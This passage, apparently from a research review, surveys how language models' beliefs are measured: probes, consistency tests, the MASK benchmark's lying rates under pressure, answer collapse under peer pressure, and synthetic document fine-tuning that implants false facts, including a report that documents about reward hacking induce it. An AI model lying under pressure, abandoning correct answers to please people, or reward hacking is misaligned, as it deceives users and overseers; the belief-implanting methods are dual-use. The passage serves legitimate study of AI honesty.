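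P(True), which is based on asking the model whether the answer is true, was also the most reliable guide to correctness when the user pushed a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.85 before the objection and 0.86 after it. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while that of stated confidence, which is based on asking the model how sure it is, rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. On another model, Phi-4, stated confidence rose after all four messages. On questions not used to train the probe, the rise in the probe's output for persistent errors held up only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tran found disagreement between the measures more widely. The experiments used short trivia-style questions and open models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

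In the same study, asking Qwen2.5-7B again corrected none of its errors. Saying only "I think that's wrong" corrected 12 errors but led the model to change 71 right answers to wrong ones. Objecting and supplying the right answer corrected 65 errors.

### Whether reported probabilities fit together

Degrees of belief should also be consistent with each other. Someone who is 90% sure that it will rain shouldn't be 60% sure that it won't. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether models' reported probabilities obey such rules. They wrote 517 uncertain claims with the help of GPT-4o, for example that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version. Probability theory then requires that

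P(claim) + P(negation) = 1

P(narrower claim) ≤ P(claim) ≤ P(broader claim)

Seven models rated the claims one at a time from 0% to 100%, and Freedman and Toni averaged each model's five ratings of a claim. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases. For Llama 3 8B, this happened in 94% of cases. GPT-4o rated the narrower claim less probable than the original only 66% of the time, and the broader claim more probable 74% of the time.

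The second pair of figures slightly overstates the failures, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures and models often give round numbers, which makes ties more likely. The first pair doesn't have this problem. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference on average. Averaging over GPT-4o's token probabilities for the possible ratings didn't help much either. Its totals were still off by more than 10 points in 58% of cases, so the errors aren't due only to chance in which number the model writes.

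One response is that people break these rules too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4's probability judgements as incoherent in much the same way as human ones. If incoherence ruled out degrees of belief, people wouldn't have any either. Hofweber and colleagues also ask why a model that learns from incoherent text should be coherent at all.

This response defends the idea that models have degrees of belief, but it doesn't make the measurements of them reliable. If a model gives a claim 70% and its negation 60%, its degree of belief in the claim could be 70%, 40% or something in between, and neither answer shows which. Herrmann and Levinstein require some coherence for this reason. However, the failure rates are probably out of date, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and Smolin and Wilder found much more consistency in capable recent models.

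### Whether any of these numbers is a degree of belief

Keeling and Street doubt that the usual techniques reveal a model's degrees of belief, even if it has some. They raise a separate problem for each technique.

A model's stated confidence depends on chance, because the number is sampled. A researcher can largely overcome this by asking many times. How often sampled answers agree also depends on settings the researcher chooses, such as temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens. But they see no positive reason to expect the resulting frequencies to match the model's confidence.

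Token probabilities apply to words, but beliefs are about propositions, so a researcher needs a rule for getting from token probabilities to beliefs. Keeling and Street try three such rules on the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

- **Take the probability of "Yes".** This ignores "Sure" and "Absolutely", which mean the same.
- **Add up all the ways of assenting.** Some probability always goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for assent and dissent don't add up to 1.
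- **Divide assent by assent plus dissent.** This is the formula that Hofweber and colleagues use. It leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Yet it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" in a single number.

Any such rule also faces the problem that rewording the question changes the probabilities.

The best reply is that a measure can be informative without being equal to a degree of belief. People don't usually assume that the first number someone gives is exactly how confident they are. Researchers can instead argue that a degree of belief best explains a pattern of answers and behaviour. Keeling and Street find this approach promising, but in 2024 they considered the evidence inconclusive.

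The evidence is better now. Kumaran and colleagues found an internal state that controls stated confidence, and Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's answers to many different prompts from a single number. But the same reasoning makes it hard to treat all four measures as readings of one state, since they correlate weakly and respond to different things. The working definition of belief requires a state that carries information about the truth and guides what the model does. In Kumaran's tests, token probability was more informative about the truth, while stated confidence was more closely tied to what the model did, so neither can stand in for the model's belief without a check on the other.

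## Belief measured as a consistent answer to neutral questions

To find out whether a model is lying, researchers need to know which answer it takes to be true, so that they can compare it with what the model says when it has a reason to say something else. They don't need its exact degree of belief. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *The MASK Benchmark* this way. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to factual questions when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with it. This is world-directed elicitation, because the model never has to describe its own attitude.

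If B is what the model believes and S is what it states, then Ren and colleagues use these definitions:

- The model lies if S differs from B and it intends the receiver to believe S.
- The model is inaccurate if B is false.

Under these definitions, a model is lying if it tries to deceive someone by asserting a claim it believes is false, even if the claim is true.

### How MASK finds a belief

One proposition in MASK concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5%. The rate was 11.4%, so "was" is correct. The test has five steps, shown here with a pressure prompt and an indirect question that are both invented.

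1. **Apply pressure.** A prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement. It might cast the model as press officer to a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty, and then have a journalist ask about the rate.
2. **Ask neutrally.** In a separate exchange, with only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the researchers ask directly about the poverty rate three times.
3. **Ask indirectly.** For yes-or-no propositions like this one, they add two questions about related details, such as whether fewer than one American in twenty was poor.
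4. **Classify the replies.** Another language model, the judge, sorts each reply into "above 5%", "not above 5%" or no clear answer. "Some people say" is too vague to count as an answer, but "all scientific evidence indicates" is clear enough.
5. **Compare.** Software checks the statement made under pressure against the belief, and the belief against the facts.

If the model's answers to neutral questions conflict, or its answer is "I don't know", MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count any statement made under pressure as a lie.

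| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "above 5%" | "Not above 5%" | Lie | Accurate |
| All "not above 5%" | "Not above 5%" | Honest | Inaccurate |
| All "above 5%" | Avoids the question | Evasive | Accurate |
| Mixed | "Not above 5%" | No belief | Scored as inaccurate |

The indirect questions make it harder to pass by luck. A model that answered by tossing a coin would give the same answer three times with probability 1/4, but all five of its answers would be consistent with probability 1/16. The indirect questions also detect a model that repeats a memorised sentence without drawing the obvious conclusions from it. Propositions about numbers, such as the exact poverty rate, have no indirect questions, so MASK tests these by repetition alone.

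For some examples, MASK doesn't elicit a belief. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about a repeat of the study, points out that 274 of the 1,000 public examples state the relevant facts in the prompt. For these, MASK assumes without testing that the model believes what it has just read. This assumption is usually reasonable.

MASK would also record a lie as an honest mistake if the model told the same lie in every neutral conversation.

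### Lying rates in 2025

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models they highlighted, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The table shows four of the ten and one very small model. "Neither" covers evasive replies and cases with no belief. The fifth column, calculated from the published figures, gives lies as a share of cases in which the model either lied or was honest.

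| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among clear statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same lying rate, but when Llama 3.1 405B committed to an answer, it lied more than half the time. The small Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lying rate in the table, mainly because it rarely both had a belief and made a clear statement about it.

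MASK's main honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate. The blog post *Smarter models lie less* criticizes this score because it improves if a model becomes more evasive or less consistent. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers replied that a model that always evades should get a lying rate of zero because it never asserts a falsehood, but conceded that MASK also marks lies of omission as evasion. The objection and the reply are both fair, and the simplest remedy is to report honest answers, lies and other responses separately, as the full results do.

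Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation, with a rank correlation of 87.3% (100% would mean that the two rankings were identical). For the honesty score, the correlation was −59.9%, so models with more training computation tended to lie more. Part of this correlation is an artefact, because a small model with few consistent beliefs has few opportunities to lie. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no belief, the negative correlation became weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once. They are therefore confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but they don't firmly claim that it gets worse.

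The repeated runs also show how much chance affects the results. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples in a single run and on 63.0% at least once in ten runs. The automatic judge adds further error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the judge's 86.4% of the time.

### Asking the model whether it lied

All the scores so far compare a neutral answer about the world with one given under pressure. To check whether the mismatches were lies, Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its own conduct. After each reply to a pressure prompt, they sent a follow-up meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned role, and recorded whether the model admitted to lying. Excluding evasive replies, its admissions and denials matched MASK's classifications in 83.6% of cases.

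Lies made up 67% of GPT-4o's clear statements, so a model that confessed every time would have matched the verdicts in about two-thirds of cases. This makes the result less impressive, but it is still clearly better than that baseline. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model stayed in its role.

The model's self-reports don't show that it remembers deciding to lie. It could reread its statement, work out whether the statement is true, and say it lied if not. That would amount to answering a second neutral question about the world, so the two answers should match. An outside model could do the same by reading the conversation. The self-reports therefore support MASK's verdicts, but they don't show that the model has special knowledge of its own intentions.

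### Newer scores and the problem of role-play

The 2025 lying rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced, and the choice of prompts probably inflated some of the rates. According to Scale Labs, people tested the pressure prompts on particular 2024 models as they wrote them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and looked for prompts that worked. Nobody adapted the prompts to later models.

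Several later scores are much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score was 73.4% on the original scoring. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. The replication study tested seven newer models. Most still fitted the earlier pattern, in which honesty falls as scale increases, but two were far more honest than that pattern predicts.

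Scores from different companies aren't always comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.90%. Both figures come from MASK-Rectified, a modified test that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Without scores for old and new models on the same test, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from greater honesty and how much from the change in grading.

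xAI's change does address a real gap. Lying requires an intention to deceive, and MASK doesn't test for one. Ren and colleagues instead wrote realistic situations, such as grant proposals and press statements, in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" satisfies S ≠ B without lying, and a model might treat the press officer's job as a part to play. Deciding whether it did requires a judgement about how the model understood the situation, which its answers to neutral questions about poverty can't supply.

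One way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask a further question whose answer depends on it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses such questions and has a judge decide whether the reply fits the model's earlier false claim, contradicts it, hedges or makes no sense. If a model playing a press officer denies that poverty was above 5% but then recommends a relief budget large enough for 11% of the population, it probably didn't believe its denial. A reply that fits the claim is weaker evidence, since a model playing the role well would also answer consistently.

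### When a perfectly consistent answer collapses

MASK treats consistency as a sign that a model really holds a belief. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested how much the simplest kind of consistency, repeating the same answer, can show. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then asked the questions again after showing the model the same wrong answer from several other supposed AI agents. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

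For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it named Jacob Palis after six other agents had done so. The prompt asked for "your own best answer based on your training" and didn't ask the model to be agreeable or to play a part.

Chance explains almost none of this fall. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the probability that it answers correctly on all 30 attempts is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so it may have been less reliable on a few of the 995 questions than it appeared. But even if its true accuracy on all of them were 90%, it would have scored about 90%, not 33.8%.

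The size of the fall depends on the set-up. In a later test of the same model, Xu and colleagues again showed it six agents who all gave the wrong answer. Accuracy was 81% on the facts the researchers expected to be most secure and 62% on those they expected to be least secure. The 33.8% from the pilot study is therefore not typical of how peer pressure affects models.

### Asking about neighbouring facts

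To predict which answers would survive, Xu and colleagues asked about related facts. They collected 2,000 facts, each with about eight "neighbour" questions that they checked with the help of human experts. The neighbours of a fact about a person might ask where the person worked or when they lived. For a fact with m neighbours, the score is

target accuracy × (accuracy on neighbour 1 × … × accuracy on neighbour m)^(1/m)

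Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 20% of the time. Its score is 1 × (1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.65. If the model always got even one neighbour wrong, its score would be zero.

They then took only facts with perfect sample agreement and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how far accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original level, when the model received a contribution from another agent. Some contributions contained a wrong answer, while others contained only true facts about a wrong candidate. The last two columns show the fall after the model received a further message with a request to reconsider.

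| Model | High score | Low score | High score, reconsidered | Low score, reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |

In all four models, answers with well-known neighbours were more stable. This supports MASK's use of indirect questions, since related questions revealed a weakness that 30 repetitions had not. Indirect questions are still a limited test, because even high-scoring answers often changed.

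The neighbour score has two weaknesses as a measure of belief. High-scoring facts were also more popular and less difficult, so the score may partly measure how familiar a subject is. It also counts correct answers rather than consistent ones, so someone who believes that Jacob Palis held the post, and has a complete and coherent set of matching false beliefs, would score zero.

### Changed, never firm or only overridden

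The model's switch from Viana to Palis has three possible interpretations, and each has a different consequence for defining belief by consistency.

The model may have changed its mind. If six colleagues remembered a different name for an official from 2012, you might reasonably conclude that you were wrong. The model's new answer would then be sincere, and its answer to the neutral question would still be a good measure of what it believed before it heard from the others. The change would last only for that conversation, because the experiment doesn't alter the model itself. In a new conversation, it would presumably name Viana again.

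A model may answer a question consistently without ever having held the belief firmly. Xu and colleagues give the example of a railway that ran from Belfast, Maine. A model named Belfast as its origin every time and even added that Belfast is in Waldo County. But when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. After reading that "verified records" placed Burnham Junction in the county, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction. The repeated answers had shown only that the model answered that one question consistently. A wrong answer to a related question is not always such good evidence of a weak belief, though. The model also denied that "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii, although it had learned that Queen Emma co-founded one. Without her title, it may not have linked the name to her.

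Or the model may have kept its belief and said something else. The best evidence for this is that asking the models to reconsider, without giving them new facts, recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four. For Qwen3 30B, the drop in accuracy on low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. This suggests that in at least some cases the right answer was still available to the model when it gave the wrong one. Tran's finding that P(True) fell sharply when a model adopted a user's wrong answer also fits this explanation.

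The three explanations probably apply to different questions. The Belfast answer looks like a belief that was never firm, while cases where the model returns to its original answer on reflection look more like deference. Researchers could test which explanation applies by measuring P(True) for both names after the switch, or by asking when the 2012 vice-president was born and seeing which man's birth year the model gives. Xu and colleagues recorded only the answers, so their data can't show how often each explanation is right.

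MASK partly avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed "new evidence" for a falsehood, because these might change the model's belief. A politician's wish for good publicity is not evidence about poverty, so a model that changes its answer to please the politician has probably not changed its mind. But six independent answers are evidence, so if researchers applied MASK's comparison to the 995 questions, many of the hundreds of mismatches they would find between belief and statement might be changes of mind or signs of a weak belief rather than lies.

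Resistance to other people's answers isn't always desirable. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on 100 facts it hadn't known and taught it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. When other agents pressured it, the model answered correctly 58.1% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But they warn that the same technique could also make a false answer harder to correct. A model should keep its belief when it reads irrelevant remarks and change it when it reads good evidence against it. If the added text in a test is always misleading, a model can score well by ignoring all of it.

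### Consistency without right and wrong answers

Tests of consistency often favour models that know more. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which also defines belief by consistent answers, tries to limit this problem in a test of logic. The test checks whether a model that accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, also accepts B. For example, a model that accepts that bats are mammals, and that mammals feed their young on milk, should accept that bats feed their young on milk. The test excludes examples where the model doesn't accept both premises, so ignorance about bats doesn't count as incoherence. Larger models were somewhat more coherent, but the most coherent was Claude 1.2, an early model. The paper warns that answers to questions provide only "a narrow window" on a model's beliefs and that the consistency may not carry over to other settings.

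*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) removes the influence of knowledge more thoroughly. It uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, and tests whether the model's belief stays the same as a logical conversation gets longer. Knowing more therefore can't improve a model's score, and a change of belief can't be the correction of a mistake. The test is a useful complement to the neighbour score, which rewards only correct answers.

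Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on computer code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent text don't necessarily go together. In MASK, larger models answered neutral questions consistently more often. Those questions have right answers, and a model that knows the right answer will tend to repeat it, so some of the apparent gain in consistency may be a gain in knowledge.

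## Training that changes what a model says it believes

Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief and see which of its answers change. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they have one language model write thousands of texts that look like news articles or textbook pages and take a false claim for granted. They then train another model to predict those texts, much as in pre-training. The texts don't show a chatbot answering questions, so if the trained model later repeats the claim in conversation, it has carried the claim over from one kind of text to another.

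### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One of them was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers described a world in which the claim is true. For Kansas, they supplied a 52–48% result and an account of the turnout.
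2. A model planned many kinds of document set in that world, then wrote and revised 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document, mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the result. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, the researchers tried a persuasive system prompt (instructions a model receives before the conversation) and a method that edits individual associations inside the model.

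Most of their tests use world questions.

| Test | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Did the Kansas amendment pass? | World question |
| Multiple choice | Choose between the true and the false answer | World question |
| Comparison | Decide which of two detailed accounts is more likely to be true | World question |
| Implication or estimate | Estimate bakeries' maintenance costs, if cakes supposedly bake at 450°F | World question about a consequence |
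| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Use of the fact |
| Warning | Answer the open question after being told to say what you believe | World question with an instruction about belief |
| Surprising beliefs | Do you have any surprising beliefs? | Belief question |

Models trained on the documents usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, even on estimates several steps removed from it, but did so less reliably for the most absurd facts. The system prompt also worked well on these tests, while editing associations mostly failed.

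### What a warning reveals

Before the open question about Kansas, the warning told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, but the model with the system prompt answered that voters had defeated it.

In this case, a plain question about the world got similar answers from a model that had absorbed the claim and from one that was only going along with its prompt, while an instruction about belief revealed a difference between them. But the instruction also mentioned false training and asked for common sense, so the word "believe" may not be what revealed it. Slocum and colleagues found much the same difference when they only told the models to scrutinise their knowledge.

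They also told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that the fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on the open and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also gave false answers much less often than the document-trained models did when those answers would have caused real harm, at least for the moderately plausible facts. This is good evidence that the document-trained models weren't just pretending.

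Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the researchers encouraged the model to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

The method did not fully work for the absurd facts. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its answers to two questions about the world conflicted, so by MASK's standard it had no belief about gravity.

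When a simulated web search returned the true account, the document-trained models often changed their answers to match it. The original model was about as easily swayed by a search result that supported the false account, so this doesn't show that the trained models' beliefs were especially weak.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model believes an implanted fact. Researchers know what they trained the model on, but to check whether it believes the claim, they have to use the same methods they would use for any other belief. Role-play and sensitivity to context can mislead them in both cases.

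These models also acquire beliefs differently from a person being persuaded. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little effect on the others, although the models recognised the documents as false when asked. A person who read such a notice would normally discount what followed. By contrast, when the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the fact was true, it stopped asserting the fact once they removed the instructions.

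### When a model describes its implanted belief

The question about surprising beliefs does ask models what they believe, and they often answered it by naming the implanted fact. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages, so the question may have prompted the models to recall those documents. This is a simpler explanation than agreement between what the models say they believe and what they say is true.

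Slocum and colleagues also told models that their recent training included some false information and asked them to identify it. In other conversations, the researchers asked the same question but described the information as true. The models mentioned the implanted fact about equally often in both cases. This supports the explanation that they were reporting what was prominent in their training rather than what they judged to be false.

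Adding the tag and the web pages almost eliminated the models' ability to identify the fact in this way but didn't greatly weaken their belief in it. A model can therefore keep giving the implanted answer about Kansas without being able to say that the answer came from its training. It may still say that it believes the claim, just as someone may be sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing where they learned it.

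Developers can also train a model on conversations in which it states beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tried this with liberal and conservative views. The model's answers changed less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected its results on a test of gender bias.

### A belief supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed, then tested the model on facts that were not in the training data.

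An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers met this standard. It often followed the fact but said that the fact came from the prompt. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. When a user objected to the claim, the new model was still worse at defending it than a model trained on a single fact.

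It makes sense to exclude answers that cite the prompt. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" can repeat a claim without asserting it, like Robin reading from her worksheet. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to teach the model to follow the fact without citing its source. The belief rate rose further, and on some tests it matched the rate from single-fact training. They warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to leave out the source without changing what it takes to be true.

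### Teaching Qwen that it has a false belief

These experiments train a model on claims about the world, but the 2026 blog post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes one that trained a model on claims about its own beliefs. The training documents followed the pattern "Qwen believes X, even though X is false". In one example, Qwen believes the enzyme carbonic anhydrase works with magnesium, even though it works with zinc. The post calls the claim about Qwen a meta-belief and the claim about the enzyme a direct belief.

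Each meta-belief had about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens. They described the error but didn't include examples of Qwen making it. The researchers then asked 16 questions, four times each, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

- **Eight questions about the meta-belief.** Some treated Qwen as a third party, such as what Qwen gets wrong about enzymes. Others addressed the model directly, such as "What factual errors do you make about metalloenzyme chemistry?"
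- **Eight questions about the direct belief.** These were world questions, such as whether carbonic anhydrase uses zinc or magnesium.

The researchers tested the model with four different system prompts and with no system prompt. Two of the prompts told the model that it was Qwen, one told it that it was Claude, and one told it to role-play Qwen as well as it could.

After training, the model accepted the claim about Qwen's error with every prompt. But it gave the false answer about chemistry more often when told it was Qwen than when told it was Claude or told nothing, and most often when told to role-play. In one pair of answers, which the researchers picked to show the contrast, the model said that another enzyme can work without lipoic acid when it was told it was Qwen, and that the enzyme can't when it was told it was Claude.

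Training a model on claims about what it believes can therefore change its answers about the world, but only partly. The effect was moderate for most harmless errors and absent for one about haemoglobin. It was much weaker for dangerous errors, such as the claim that the toxic compound nickel carbonyl forms only under industrial conditions. When the model was given the documents in the conversation instead of being trained on them, it still said that Qwen had the false belief, but its answers about chemistry stayed correct under every prompt.

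In the first person, the documents' claim would be "I believe that the enzyme uses magnesium, but it uses zinc", a version of Moore's paradox. A model speaking as Qwen contradicts what it has learned about Qwen if it answers "zinc", and what it has learned about the enzyme if it answers "magnesium". When it answers "zinc", its description of Qwen's belief comes from the documents and doesn't match its own answer. Text about a model can therefore change how it describes its beliefs without changing what it says is true, which is a good reason to prefer questions about the world.

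The match is still imperfect evidence about ordinary belief questions, because nobody asked the model "Do you believe that carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium?" It might have answered no after considering the chemistry, even though it had just listed this belief among Qwen's errors.

The researchers consider the result negative because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They suspect that "You are Qwen3" works as an instruction to role-play, which would explain why the explicit request to role-play had the largest effect. They propose training the identity into the model and then testing it without a system prompt.

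Training a model on descriptions of its behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is graded. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it, yet training on them could make it more or less common. Descriptions of a model that developers include in its training may therefore become partly true because the model learned them.

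### Disclaimers about beliefs and preferences

The most familiar trained self-description is a disclaimer such as "As an AI, I have no beliefs." *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* measured similar denials in 115 models, using about 40 conversations per model. In each conversation, the model first said what creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment" and then wrote a response to that prompt. Finally, it described what its thinking had been like and rated it on 16 scales, for example from automatic to intentional. Another language model judged whether the first and last answers contained a denial.

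| Model | Denial when asked to choose | Denial in the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| All 115 models | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |

The Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences or experiences in 82–95% of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. This large difference between developers suggests that denial depends heavily on how each company trains its models. A model may also give such a denial to one question about itself but answer another normally. GPT-5.1, for example, usually chose a prompt for its own enjoyment without objection, then denied having experiences when the survey asked about them.

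These figures don't show how often a model would disclaim having beliefs when asked "Do you believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda?" The study's questions were about preferences and experience, with no matching questions about the world. It also gave the same label to flat denials and to answers that called the question uncertain. Without an experiment on matched questions, there are only a few clues. In the Kansas example, three versions of Llama were told to answer according to what they believed. All three said whether the amendment had passed, and none denied having beliefs. But three transcripts are very little evidence, and Llama models rarely issue denials anyway. A Qwen 3.5 model might have responded differently.

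Models can also respond to questions about the world with a disclaimer. When Slocum and colleagues asked Llama about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time, often citing its knowledge cutoff. After training on documents about the events, it still declined about 20% of the time.

The Qwen3-32B experiment produced a similar result. The researchers taught the model about real events from 2025 and also that Qwen's knowledge ended in October 2024. The model then declined to answer questions about those events 17% of the time when role-playing Qwen, 5% when told it was Qwen, 2% when told it was Claude, and never without a system prompt. Before this training, it had declined 36–56% of the time. Learning about the events removed most of the refusals, but what the model had learned about Qwen's cutoff still prevented some answers. Researchers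 comparing a model's stated beliefs with its answers about what is true should therefore count disclaimers for both.

### Statements about the model itself

Questions about what is true avoid a model's trained self-description only when they are not about the model. Training a model to deny being sentient can affect its answer to "Is it true that you are sentient?" just as it can affect its answer to "Do you believe that you are sentient?" The two answers might agree because both repeat the trained denial.

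Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, used questions of the first kind. They define sentience as having subjective experience. They wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and made versions about large language models in general and about humans. They also negated each question and added questions about emotions and the senses. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters.

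To check whether the model's answers were truthful, they trained probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some prompts told the model to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", so the probes could learn to separate what the model took to be true from what it was about to say. The table shows the average probability of "Yes" for the general questions and the output of the most reliable probe.

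| Model | About humans | About language models | About "you" | Probe, about "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The models attributed experience to humans and denied it to themselves, and the probe's results matched these answers. The probe still indicated disbelief when Qwen3-32B was instructed to answer "Yes" to everything. Two other probes often indicated disbelief in both "you are conscious" and "you are not conscious", and their results changed much more when the prompt forced an answer. Kaiser and Enderby consider these two less reliable and conclude that there is no clear evidence that the denials are untruthful.

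Some of the apparent claims to experience were misunderstandings. On questions about hearing, touch, smell and taste, GPT-OSS-20B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.71 when the questions used "you", but 0.00 when they used "large language models". In their written reasoning, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes took "you" to mean the user or people in general, and they also misread double negatives. An answer to a question about "you" therefore may not show what the model believes about itself.

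A 2025 study by Berg and colleagues, which Kaiser and Enderby discuss, points the other way. The researchers asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to do self-referential exercises, such as focusing on focus itself. The models then often reported subjective experience, which they almost always denied under the control prompts. In Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made the model claim to be conscious more often, and strengthening them made it do so less often. One possible interpretation is that models are playing a role when they deny being conscious.

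Kaiser and Enderby suggest two ways to reconcile the findings. The features may track compliance with post-training instead of deception. Suppressing them would then change the model's belief about itself, not expose a hidden one. Or the exercises may produce internal states that the model interprets as experience and that are absent when someone simply asks. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* also objects that results from small models don't settle whether large ones deny what their behaviour suggests. Within the Qwen family, larger models denied sentience more firmly, but the largest that Kaiser and Enderby tested had only 32 billion parameters.

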